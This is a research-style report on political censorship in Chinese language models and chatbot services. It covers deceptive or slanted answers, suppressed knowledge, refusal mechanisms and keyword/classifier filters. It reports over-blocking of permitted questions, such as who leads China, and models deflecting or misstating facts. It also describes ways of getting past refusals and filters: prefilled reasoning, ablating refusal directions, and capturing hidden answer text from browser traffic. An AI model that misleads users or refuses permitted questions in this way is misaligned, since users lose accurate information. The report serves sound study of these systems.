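The rate of 11 per cent is low compared with the results of *R1dacted*, but the two studies measured different things. Many of Qiu and colleagues' topics were ordinary news stories, and their test did not detect answers that repeated the official line.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to estimate what R1 would have written without censorship by feeding each chain of reasoning to V3 and treating V3's reply as the expected answer. Compared with these replies, R1's actual answers often lacked words such as "government" and "transparency". On general social issues, they used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, words that are common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper.

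This part of the audit is less convincing. V3 received the reasoning as a new prompt, so it may have reviewed the text instead of answering the original question. That would explain why the words most often missing from R1's answers included "comment", "dimension" and "objective", which belong in a review. The direct comparison of R1's reasoning with its answers does not have this problem.

### From refusing to guiding opinion

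When a model refuses to answer, users can tell that the provider doesn't want to discuss something. The Party has long preferred a broader policy it calls public opinion guidance, which also includes choosing which facts people see. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, argues that Alibaba has trained its Qwen3 models to guide opinion in this way.

The group asked a Qwen3 model about China's international reputation. The answer praised China's renewable energy, foreign infrastructure programme and poverty reduction, and mentioned no criticism. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2025, views of China were broadly negative around the world, though improving. The answer would mislead by leaving this out, even if every achievement it listed were real.

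The researchers then wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning, which was about remembering what its training had taught it to say about China. The model continued with a list of rules: keep the answer "positive and constructive", focus on China's achievements and avoid anything critical. On China's human rights reputation, the rules included avoiding direct references to Western countries or their standards. When the researchers asked about the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the model's rules were to use neutral and objective language.

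The model may have invented plausible rules rather than repeated real instructions, because the opening sentence implied that such rules existed. The group acknowledges that it is still testing the method. The contrast between countries is more informative than the exact wording, because similar openings produced positive rules only for China.

A comparison of two generations of Qwen supports the group's view. *Guided Intelligence* (2026), a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues from the same group, found that a small Qwen2.5 model would discuss the Tiananmen massacre in several languages. On other subjects it had a subtler slant and tended to play down criticism of China. A larger, newer Qwen3 model refused questions that the older one had answered, often using the language of official statements. Alibaba therefore seems to have added refusals as well as guidance. Qwen3's answers also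 varied by language. It aggressively defended the government's actions in Xinjiang in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi. The researchers repeated each question only a few times, so their results can't be used to estimate how often the models respond in these ways.

Web search can weaken the effect of such training. In a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, the model repeated official positions on Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy when it had no internet access. With access, it gave balanced answers on some of these subjects and drew on foreign sources such as Human Rights Watch, although the service cut off several other answers partway through.

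This model's answers also differed by language. In an evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, they agreed with about 26 per cent of a set of Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English.

### Newer models

Tests from April 2026 suggest that training on Chinese politics can distort answers about other countries. CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and tested the same questions about Taiwan separately. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with Australia, then turned to China's commitment to peace under the Communist Party. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. Words such as "opposition" or "human rights" affected how often the models switched, while the choice of country made little difference.

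This resembles the spread of censorship in the Taiwan experiment. If a model has learned to recite official phrases whenever a question mentions human rights, it may also recite them when asked about human rights in Estonia. The problem was worse in Chinese. On the ten most affected topics, material about China displaced much of the reply in 24 per cent of English answers and 59 per cent of Chinese ones. Qwen 3.5 was an exception, at about 14 per cent in both languages.

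CEIAS asked each question only once per language and used Claude to score the answers. It accessed the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosting companies, some of which may have added their own instructions.

Liu and colleagues tested Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 with tighter controls. They wrote 216 requests in English for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set a third of them in China, a third in a foreign democracy and a third in an invented place. The three versions differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China, 24.0 per cent of those set abroad and 28.5 per cent of those set in the invented place. American models also refused more often when the setting was China, but they refused only 22.9 per cent of those requests.

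A gap in the training data is unlikely to explain this pattern, because a model that can plan a petition in Canada has the knowledge to plan one in China. Still, Liu and colleagues caution that their experiment cannot separate the effects of regulation, training data and post-training.

The Chinese models also refused more of the requests that involved organising other people (59.7 per cent) than of those that only expressed an opinion (32.6 per cent). They even refused more than half of the requests to organise support for the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. However, the models refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, which is more than that research would suggest.

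When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the models often deflected instead of refusing. Deflections made up 23 per cent of their answers to the political requests, compared with 2 per cent in English. An audit that counted only refusals would have made the models look more open in Chinese than they were.

Some recent refusals come from a company's interface rather than the model's training. *InfoOps Bench (2026)* measured how often 19 models complied with requests involving political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of the benign requests but only 18 per cent of those critical of China. Kimi K3's rate was 64 percentage points lower for the China-critical requests, but Moonshot's interface had blocked 55 of those 200 outright. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension? (2026)* tested Kimi K2.6 on questions about company reports. Moonshot's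 interface refused 20 of the questions, including six about the video game maker Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. Kimi answered all 20 when the researchers sent them through another company.

Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's platform as refusals, so filters may account for part of their 86.1 per cent. The deflections are more likely to come from the models themselves, because a filter can block a request about a petition but would not normally write a reply explaining the official channels for complaints.

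## What a censored model still knows

A model that refuses to discuss June 1989 may still have the facts in its weights. If training has only suppressed them, the model can state them under some conditions, for instance in another language, but no wording will bring out facts that training has removed. This matters to a provider because suppressed facts can appear in answers it didn't anticipate.

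Showing that a model knows a fact is much easier than showing that it doesn't. One correct, specific answer is good evidence that it does, but even a hundred wrong answers don't rule it out, because the next attempt might succeed.

Some evidence of suppression can be found without special methods. Alibaba's QwQ recounted the 1989 Tiananmen killings in its reasoning before declining to summarise them. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports that GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 politically sensitive questions it was asked in English. In Chinese, the same model refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Missing knowledge cannot explain these refusals, because the model had supplied the facts in English.

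### Recovering withheld facts

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) measured how much a censored model still knows. The researchers had an American model write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each question five times. They kept 100 of the questions it answered least accurately, used ten to tune their methods and tested the models on the other 90.

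They also needed a list of facts that a good answer should contain. They collected 20 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, kept the facts that appeared in at least three of them and had a Google model check each fact. This produced more than 1,500 facts. For a question about the symbols people use to remember June 4, the list included candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the image of Tank Man.

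Each model then answered every question ten times. When asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3-32B typically replied that the government had always protected them, but it occasionally answered questions about the Uyghurs truthfully. The researchers tried several ways to draw out more facts, including different prompts, changes to the model's internal activity and further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects. The table shows the share of the facts each model stated over its ten answers, first in ordinary use and then with whichever technique recovered the most. A fact counts as stated if the model gave it correctly more often than it contradicted it.

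| Model | Stated, ordinary use (%) | Contradicted (%) | Never mentioned (%) | Stated, best technique (%) | Contradicted (%) | Never mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8 | 22.2 | 9.0 | 85.9 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5 | 43.8 | 29.8 | 73.2 | 20.2 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 49.1 | 92.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 27.9 | 91.7 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
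| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 32.2 | 28.3 | 80.5 | 7.2 | 12.2 |

GPT-4.1 mini's answers contained 97.8 per cent of the facts. This score is near the maximum because the facts came from the model's own answers.

None of the techniques gave the models material about the 12 subjects, so the recovered facts must already have been in the weights. Guesswork might explain a few of the vaguer ones. For example, a model prompted to be critical could guess that the authorities restricted religious practice, but it is very unlikely to guess the name of a statue. For well-known events, the results are strong evidence that post-training suppresses knowledge and leaves most of it in place.

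The suppression also seems fragile. Both Qwen3 models became more truthful after further training on ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to honesty or China. Unrelated questions and answers earlier in the conversation had a similar effect. But honesty fell when the training used the same instructions with answers written by a DeepSeek model, so not all further training weakens censorship.

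No technique eliminated all the false statements. In ordinary use, 37.6 per cent of the DeepSeek model's answers contradicted at least one fact on the list, and the most effective technique reduced this to 5.6 per cent. For Qwen3.5-397B, the share fell from 43.8 to 13.8 per cent. The share for GPT-4.1 mini was 3.9 per cent.

### Recognising false answers

If a model has the correct facts, it might be able to identify its own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues tested this by showing each Qwen3 model its earlier answers as if another model had written them. Qwen3-32B labelled 80.9 per cent of its untruthful answers as false, along with 8.3 per cent of its truthful ones. The smaller model labelled more of its untruthful answers as false (95.5 per cent), but also 29 per cent of its truthful ones.

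The smaller model did much worse when the researchers asked whether its last answer had been inaccurate. It described 20.5 per cent of its untruthful answers as inaccurate, and 51.6 per cent of its truthful ones. A model's statements about its own honesty are therefore a poor guide to the knowledge it contains.

Even the better results probably overstate how well this would work in practice, because the researchers left out partly true answers. A model could also spot many false answers by their official tone, without checking them against any facts.

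The results of a second method are harder to explain by tone. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity as it processed statements about unrelated subjects, such as the largest mammal. Each statement appeared once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate, so the probe could not rely on the statement's wording. The probe then flagged 68.7 per cent of the smaller model's untruthful political answers and only 3.2 per cent of its truthful ones. It was less useful for Qwen3-32B, where it also flagged 43 per cent of the truthful answers. At least in the smaller model, internal activity does seem to differ between true and false political statements.

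### From detecting a subject to refusing it

If the facts are still there, some process inside the model must stop them from reaching the answer. Researchers look for it by studying the numbers that the model computes as it reads a question. In Qwen3-8B, each layer of the model represents a token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Researchers record these lists for a set of sensitive questions and a set of similar harmless ones, then calculate the average difference between the two. They call this difference a direction. They can then give any new question a score

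*s* = (*h* − *h*₀) · *v*

where *h* is the list of numbers for the question, *h*₀ is a neutral reference point and *v* is the direction. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. A high score can be read as "this is a forbidden subject".

Such readings are easy to over-interpret. Frank used 24 sensitive questions and 24 matched harmless ones, and a probe separated the two groups perfectly in all nine models he tested. But in Qwen3-8B, a probe also separated questions about food from questions about technology, and even two groups that he had labelled at random. With thousands of numbers to work with and only 48 questions, a probe can always find some rule that fits the labels.

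Frank therefore trained the probe on five sensitive subjects and tested it on a sixth. At the best layer of each model, the probe was right 91.7 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent with random labels. This suggests the models represent something Tibet, Hong Kong and Tiananmen have in common.

A model can detect a sensitive subject without refusing to discuss it. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, distinguished political questions from others but refused none of them in English. In Qwen3.5-9B, which Alibaba released in February 2026, the probe identified every held-out subject. The model still replied to all 16 of Frank's questions in Chinese, although two replies were stock phrases close to a refusal. An AI judge gave the rest the maximum score for following the Party line. The judge may have been too strict, since in a related test it flagged political evasion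 far more often than a human reader did.

Researchers can test whether a direction causes refusals by changing the model's activity along it and seeing how the answers change. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) did this with a direction that separates refusing from complying. Strengthening activity along it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B raised the average probability of refusing harmless instructions from 1 per cent to nearly 100. Weakening it lowered the probability of refusing harmful requests from 91 per cent to 6. Being able to both raise and lower refusals is good evidence that the direction helps cause them. But these were general safety refusals, and political refusals might work differently.

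Frank removed the signal for political sensitivity from four models, and their outright refusals of political questions disappeared. Removing unrelated signals, such as those for sentiment or formality, never lowered the refusal rate by more than 8.3 percentage points. But most of the models had refused few questions to begin with. The DeepSeek model, for example, had refused only about 4 per cent. The result also depended on how Frank found the signal. Removing a signal based on eight subjects instead of one reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals only from 23.6 to about 18.4 per cent.

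Frank's figures only weakly support his conclusion that three of the four models answered the question once the censorship was gone. Across those three models, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and partly factual ones from five to seven. The two extra accurate answers could easily be due to chance.

In a follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank tried to find where in Qwen3-8B detecting a sensitive subject leads to a refusal. The signal for a sensitive subject forms in layers 15 and 16, near the middle of the model. A component in layer 17 then appears to start the refusal, and components in later layers strengthen it. The layer-17 component focuses on the sensitive word in a question, but on punctuation in a matched harmless question.

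He tested the component by swapping its activity between sensitive and harmless questions. Sensitive questions normally make the model less likely to continue with an ordinary answer, and the swap closed that gap by 1.13 per cent. None of 10,000 random comparisons matched the component's combined effect, so the effect is probably real, but it is tiny. In Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, disabling the equivalent component prevented none of 30 refusals, and intervening on 26 components still left 18 refusals.

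These results make it unlikely that refusal depends on a single switch. *Refusal Steering* (2025), a study of political refusals in Chinese models, likewise found that refusal signals were concentrated in deeper layers and spread over many dimensions. Its best method reduced political refusals while the model kept 99 per cent of its performance on a test of refusing harmful requests. Political censorship and ordinary safety training therefore seem at least partly separate inside the model.

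### Reasoning that stops at once

Reasoning models offer another way to see what happens between the question and the refusal. For *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built an automated search for subjects that a model refuses to discuss. They first tried it on Tulu 3, a model whose safety training data is public, and it found about five-sixths of the 36 subjects in that data. They then used it on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 further trained on the output of DeepSeek's full R1 model.

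When the researchers directly asked DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.3 to list its forbidden topics, it left out the Chinese political ones. The search found these topics, which included human rights, protests and the Chinese political system. The original Llama 3.3 discussed them, so DeepSeek's training had added refusals to a model that already had at least some of the facts. DeepSeek's version also described the student protests of 1989 when the researchers supplied the opening words of its reasoning.

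Without such help, the model usually left its reasoning empty and apologised, much as the full R1 model had done in the *R1dacted* experiments. Rager and colleagues call this thought suppression and take it as a sign that the model has memorised approved replies. They examined 300 replies, half of them refusals, to see how closely empty reasoning tracked refusals. The reasoning was empty in 96 per cent of the refusals, but only 60 per cent of the replies with empty reasoning were refusals. The others were short answers to harmless questions or longer answers that followed the Party's position. Empty reasoning is therefore a useful warning sign of censorship, but not proof of it.

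The researchers then tested whether the empty reasoning caused the refusals. They forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, and it refused only three, including one about types of tea and where they come from. If missing reasoning were enough to cause a refusal, the model should have refused far more. The sensitive subject probably triggers both the empty reasoning and the refusal.

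Rager and colleagues still think that skipping the reasoning makes refusal somewhat more likely. They compared the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of its answer, and the gap was on average 3.4 times as large when the reasoning was empty. This supports their view only if "Sorry" had the higher score to begin with, because a wider gap in favor of "Okay" would make refusal less likely.

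Cyberey and Evans found a separate internal signal for thought suppression in models trained on R1's output. When they reversed it, the models reasoned about the sensitive subject and the censorship weakened. This result is compatible with the tea experiment, because changing the signal may affect more than whether the reasoning is empty.

Censorship can also remain after attempts to train it out. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's 70B model to answer political questions, but Rager and colleagues found that a compressed copy of the retrained model refused to discuss ten groups of subjects that the uncompressed version would discuss.

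### Facts that may be missing

A model may lack some facts or contain them only in distorted form. Even with the best technique, Qwen3-VL-8B contradicted a fifth of the facts on Casademunt and colleagues' list, and Qwen3.5-397B never mentioned roughly an eighth of them. The techniques may have failed to elicit these facts, or the models may never have learned them.

False answers could also come from pre-training, as the experiments on state media suggest. If the training data contains the official account of Xinjiang far more often than any other, the model may learn that account and give it because it is the most probable text, without suppressing anything.

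Qwen3-8B seems at first to lack knowledge of the censored events. After Frank removed the model's signal for political sensitivity, it stopped refusing, but only one of its 96 answers was accurate. Of the 96, 39 per cent described the wrong event and 20 per cent gave the wrong date. The model wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and about Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation in the 1950s to criticise the Party.

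Frank attributes the errors to the way this model mixes the signal for a sensitive subject with the facts about it, so that removing one damages the other. That seems plausible, because removing the signal for harmful requests instead produced no wrong events. Some of the damage may also come from how strong the intervention was, since 19 per cent of the answers were incoherent and Frank included settings strong enough to disrupt the model's writing. In either case, the intervention caused the errors, so they don't show that Alibaba's training had already erased the facts. The larger Qwen3-32B could still state most of the facts in Casademunt and colleagues' test.

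The high recovery rates in that test apply only to famous subjects. The researchers asked for questions about the best-known aspects of each subject and kept a fact only if it appeared repeatedly in a small American model's output. They also preferred questions that Qwen3-32B sometimes answered truthfully over those it always refused. The test therefore provides little evidence of what the model knows about events that few people outside China wrote about, such as the protests in Wukan or a local official's corruption case.

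Facts about such events are the most likely to be missing, since censors have removed many of the reports. Refusal training doesn't seem to remove the better-known facts. To erase them, a provider would have to try deliberate unlearning, a different kind of training.

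## Filters on questions and answers

Training leaves most of the facts in a model, so Chinese providers also put filters around it. A filter is separate software that checks the user's question, the model's answer or both. A block occurs when the filter stops a question or removes an answer, whereas a refusal is written by the model itself. Users often can't tell the two apart. For instance, Doubao's filter inserts "Sorry, I can't answer your question", which looks like an ordinary reply from the model.

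### From the question to the screen

To find out where blocks happen, Ablove and colleagues decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the servers of five Chinese services. In one example, they sent Qwen the English request "Tell me about mass surveillance in China". It went through five stages:

1. Input check: the service examined the request before the model answered it. This one passed. Otherwise Qwen's server would have returned an error and the model would have written nothing.
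2. Web search: the service found pages from Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and MIT Technology Review, and sent the links to the browser.
3. Generation: the model began an answer with citations, which the server sent to the browser a few words at a time. It described state monitoring and a mobile app that the authorities in Xinjiang had used to carry out arbitrary detentions.
4. Output check: a filter examined the answer and stopped it in the middle of a sentence about security cameras.
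5. Display: the browser replaced the text with a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content".

The filter blocked the answer only after the sentence about detentions in Xinjiang had reached the browser. It may have been checking the text in large pieces or lagging behind the model.

Some services also block a response after the web search but before the answer begins. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat, the chatbot on Baidu's search site, sometimes fetched web pages and then stopped before the model sent any text. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped earlier, after choosing its search terms but before returning any results. In other cases, Baidu-Chat and Qwen left a complete answer on the screen and only added a warning.

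Yu reported in early 2024 that a block triggered by a sensitive word in a question or an answer forced the user to start a new conversation. A chatbot normally receives the earlier messages along with each new question, so clearing them prevents a forbidden subject from carrying over into the next answer.

### Keyword lists, classifiers and monitors

The oldest kind of filter compares text with a list of forbidden words. Keyword lists are fast, need little computing power, and always give the same result for the same text. Chinese companies had used them for years in chat apps and search engines before offering chatbots. The lists can contain combinations as well as single words. A filter that looked for "Tiananmen" together with "1989", for example, would let a tourist ask about the square's opening hours, which a filter on "Tiananmen" alone would block.

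Ablove and colleagues found that every question a service blocked at the input stage contained at least one word or combination of words that triggered a block on its own. A keyword list would produce this pattern, but so could a classifier that reacts strongly to particular words.

Classifiers can catch a forbidden statement that uses none of the listed words. Alibaba released one, Qwen3Guard, in September 2025. Its nine categories of unsafe content include "Politically Sensitive Topics", violence, self-harm and copyright violation, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). The classifier described in *SingGuard* (2026) divides political content into five types, including distortion of sensitive historical events and attacks on political figures, such as "malicious caricature".

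Even a small error rate can make a classifier block many harmless questions. Suppose one question in 1,000 is forbidden, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of the forbidden questions but also flags 1 per cent of the others. Out of a million questions, it would block 990 forbidden ones and miss ten. It would also block 9,990 harmless ones, or about ten of every eleven questions it blocked. The provider can raise the threshold for blocking to spare some harmless questions, but then more forbidden ones get through.

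Business customers can buy filtering separately from the model. Alibaba Cloud's *输入输出内容审核* ("Input and output content review") explains how developers using the company's models can add a further check on questions and answers by changing their request settings. The page gives pornography, politics and advertising as examples of what the check might find.

The main standard of 2025, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, also requires providers to have enough human monitors for the size of the service. Their duties include following national policy and analysing complaints, and the provider must improve its output in line with what they find. The monitors could not read every answer. At ten seconds each, one person could check 2,880 answers in an eight-hour day, so checking 600 million a day would take more than 200,000 people.

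### Five services and 240 questions

Ablove and colleagues provide the most detailed public measurements of these filters. They wrote their 80 questions with three experts on Chinese information controls and used English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese versions of each, 240 in total. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed each version into each service's website five times, always in a new chat with web search available, for a total of 1,200 questions per service. The researchers compared the text that reached the browser with the text on the screen and looked for signs of a block, such as an error code or a notification suggesting another topic.

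The table shows how many versions each service blocked at least once, and the stage at which it blocked most often.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Most common stage (share of the service's blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Output (79%) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Output (62%) |
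| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Input (89%) |

These totals count a version as blocked if the service blocked it in at least one of five attempts, so they make some services look stricter than a user would find them. Baidu-Chat blocked 78 per cent of the versions at least once but only 42 per cent of all attempts (504 of 1,200). DeepSeek blocked many more versions than Qwen but almost the same number of attempts (230, compared with about 223 for Qwen).

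The difference arises because input blocks were far more consistent than output blocks. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a version at the input stage, it did so in all five runs. Qwen, for example, blocked the same 33 versions every time. Baidu-Chat blocked only one attempt at this stage.

Output blocks were much less predictable. Counting each version separately for each service, the researchers found 349 that a service blocked at least once at the output stage. Only 29 of these, or 8 per cent, were blocked there in all five runs. (The paper's breakdown by service adds up to 32, which makes little difference.)

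This inconsistency could arise even if the output filters worked correctly, because they check a new answer in each run, while input filters check the same question. Suppose a model mentions a forbidden name in 60 per cent of its answers to a question, and the filter catches it every time. The chance that all five runs are blocked is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. Some of the answers that got through probably contained nothing the filters were designed to catch. The study recorded blocks but did not assess whether the remaining answers were acceptable to the authorities, so it can't show how often the filters failed.

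Language also affected the input checks. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. In English, Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, but it usually answered both in full when the researchers asked them in Chinese.

### What web search adds

Some services were more likely to block an answer when they searched the web. Excluding questions blocked at the input stage, DeepSeek answered 88 per cent of attempts when it did not search and 22 per cent when it did. The figures for Kimi were 91 and 67 per cent. Searching may not have caused the difference, because the services chose when to search and may have done so more often for sensitive questions.

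The sources the searches found could have contributed to the blocks, though. DeepSeek blocked 28 of the 33 attempts in which its search returned a Wikipedia page, but Qwen blocked only 34 of 373, so foreign sources do not always lead to a block. Seven of the 33 domains that appeared most often in the five services' results were inaccessible in mainland China, including those of Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

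A provider with its own websites can rely more on material it already controls. Baidu-Chat returned a link to one of Baidu's own pages 45 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent of Doubao's results came from Toutiao, a news platform that also belongs to ByteDance. This might partly explain why Doubao needed so few blocks, although Baidu-Chat still needed many.

### Why answers appear and then vanish

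A provider has to choose between checking an answer thoroughly and showing it quickly. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and an answer is 600 tokens long. If the service checks the whole answer before showing it, the user waits at least 12 seconds to see any text. If the service shows each word as it is written and runs a check every 100 tokens, the user can start reading immediately, but up to two seconds of unchecked text can reach the screen.

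*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) calls these two approaches full and partial detection. Full detection has more context, which helps because the end of a sentence can change the meaning of its beginning. For example, an answer that starts by describing an accusation against a Party leader may go on to deny it. Partial detection works without the ending, and a filter designed for complete texts must reprocess the growing answer at every check, which takes extra computing time. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), most filters in use still examine only finished text.

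Some newer filters check an answer as the model writes it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of Alibaba's classifier that first examines the question, then labels each new token of the answer as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. The surrounding software can then stop the answer. The classifier is trained to identify the first token at which an answer becomes unsafe, but the text before that token may already be on the user's screen. It is unclear whether Alibaba's own chatbot uses this classifier.

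A service could show each passage only after the filter has cleared it. In the example above, this would delay the answer by a little over two seconds. It would not help if a later sentence made an earlier passage unacceptable.

The services that Ablove and colleagues tested in 2025 sent answers to the browser in small pieces. When the output filter blocked an answer, the server sent an error message and the browser removed the text from view, but the user's computer had already received it. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the blocked answers that arrived were on average nearly as long as complete ones. Kimi tended to cut its answers off earlier. When the block came after a web search, the browser had also received all the links.

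When asked about the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of political upheaval from 1966 to 1976, Baidu-Chat sent a complete answer of several paragraphs to the browser but displayed only one sentence, about the modernisation of Chinese society. The hidden text described Mao as China's absolute ruler until his death.

Most users never inspect their browser's traffic, so hiding the text is probably enough for everyday use. But anyone with the right software could save the answer, and any user can take a screenshot in the seconds before it disappears. Ablove and colleagues attribute these leaks to the pressure to compete with foreign chatbots, and warn that providers may close them.

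### DeepSeek's description of its filter

In a supplement on safety, DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one of the company's filters, a "risk control system", in unusual detail. After each exchange, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and the answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with instructions to check them against 11 rules. V3's assessment determines whether the service retracts the exchange.

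This arrangement saves money because the large model reviews only the exchanges that the keyword list flags. It is also why a whole answer can disappear after the user has read it.

The rules do not mention Tiananmen, Xinjiang or the Party. One requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". Others prohibit harsh criticism or mockery, and instructions for getting around network restrictions, which would include the Great Firewall. The political detail is presumably in the keyword list, which DeepSeek has not published. DeepSeek's explanation of its models for the general public mentions "internal risk management systems" but does not describe the filter.

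The two-step system cannot be all of DeepSeek's filtering, because it starts only after an exchange. In March 2025, the service blocked some questions before the model had written anything and stopped other answers partway through. The list of Chinese Nobel laureates vanished at the letters "Liu", which suggests that a filter was checking the answer as the model wrote it. DeepSeek may have left these filters out of its published description, or changed the system at some point.

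The company tested the published system on 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. None of the categories was political. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a rejection. Rejections included refusals and blocks.

| R1's answers | Unsafe (%) | Rejected (%) | Safe and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 |
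| With the filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two. The filter removed about two-thirds of the unsafe answers, but rejections rose by more than unsafe answers fell, so it must have removed some acceptable answers too.

The filter had a much larger effect when DeepSeek added instructions designed to trick the model into ignoring its safety training. It cut unsafe answers from 85.9 to 4.3 per cent and raised rejections from 1.9 to 87.3 per cent. If political filtering works similarly, a provider can make forbidden answers much rarer, but only by leaving many questions unanswered.

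### "Who is the leader of China?"

In the clearest example of over-blocking, or blocking what the rules allow, Qwen's service withheld its model's neutral answer, which named Xi Jinping, to a simple factual question. Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek blocked the answer to the same question in at least four of five runs in each written form.

A filter that blocks answers containing Xi's name will block any correct answer to this question. The provider could add an exception for one exact wording of the answer, but the model words its answer differently each time.

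Kimi's input filter blocked the question in simplified Chinese but let it through in traditional Chinese. The words for "China" and "leader" use different characters in the two scripts, so Moonshot may have listed the phrase in only one of them. The filter also blocked the traditional Chinese versions of the other questions it blocked in simplified Chinese.

Providers have a reason to accept such mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is forbidden, *L* the cost to the provider of showing a forbidden answer and *c* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the cheaper choice whenever

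*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If showing a forbidden statement about Xi would harm the provider 1,000 times as much as annoying a user with a blocked answer, the provider should block any answer with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being forbidden. The ratio is invented, but an insult to the country's leader could plausibly harm a company far more than one dissatisfied customer would.

Under the state's 2025 standard, providers should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and answer all others. Refusing a neutral question about who leads the country is therefore more cautious than the standard calls for.

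Over-blocking also affects questions with no connection to politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* reports that DeepSeek's interface rejected five questions about the finances of the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, such as its revenue growth, with the error "Content Exists Risk". The same number of questions about the company failed with each of three DeepSeek models, which suggests that a shared filter was the cause rather than the training of any one model. The message did not identify the word or phrase responsible, so a customer would have to find it by trial and error.

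### Cutting off the user

Besides blocking a question, a provider can suspend the user who asked it. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese chatbots had to halt service to anyone who asked three improper questions in a row or five in a day.

A technical committee of the Standardization Administration of China had released the rule that February in a forerunner of the 2025 standard. It applied to users who entered "illegal or unhealthy information" that often and to anyone obviously trying to make the chatbot produce it. The provider was to take measures such as suspending service, in accordance with the law and its contract with the user.

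A limit like this could make filters more effective by restricting how many times someone can try to get past them. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting at least one forbidden answer is about 10 per cent after five attempts and 87 per cent after 100. But if the provider treats every blocked question as a violation, the filter's mistakes could also count against the user.

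The 2025 national standard drops the figures of three and five, although a provider could still choose them. It calls for providers to set their own limits for repeated violations and for violations in a single day, and to announce that they will suspend users who exceed them. Assessors check that the provider has such a rule and has published it.

Alibaba publishes no set number of violations after which it may ban users. Its *Usage Policy* says the company may stop people from using its AI products after "repeated or serious violations", and may first contact them and ask for corrective action.

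There is little public evidence of how often providers suspend users. The experiment by Ablove and colleagues provides limited evidence because it took place while the 2024 limits still applied. Each run included 33 questions that Qwen blocked at the input stage, more than six times the daily limit of five. The researchers mention restrictions on how many questions they could ask, but no suspension over the questions' content. But they used the services from the United States, and providers may treat users in mainland China more strictly, especially where an account is linked to a phone number registered to an identity card.

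## Why fixing one forbidden answer does not fix the topic

When a provider patches a forbidden answer, it works from the questions it knows about, but users will ask others. The case against relying on patches has six steps:

1. The provider learns of a forbidden answer and collects the question that produced it, along with any variants its staff can think of.
2. It adds a filter rule or trains the model on those questions.
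3. The patch covers the collected questions and an unknown number of similar ones.
4. Users ask about the same subject in wordings, languages and contexts that nobody collected.
5. The facts are still in the weights, so a question outside the patch can bring them out.
6. The provider can widen the patch, but a wider patch also stops questions that the rules allow.

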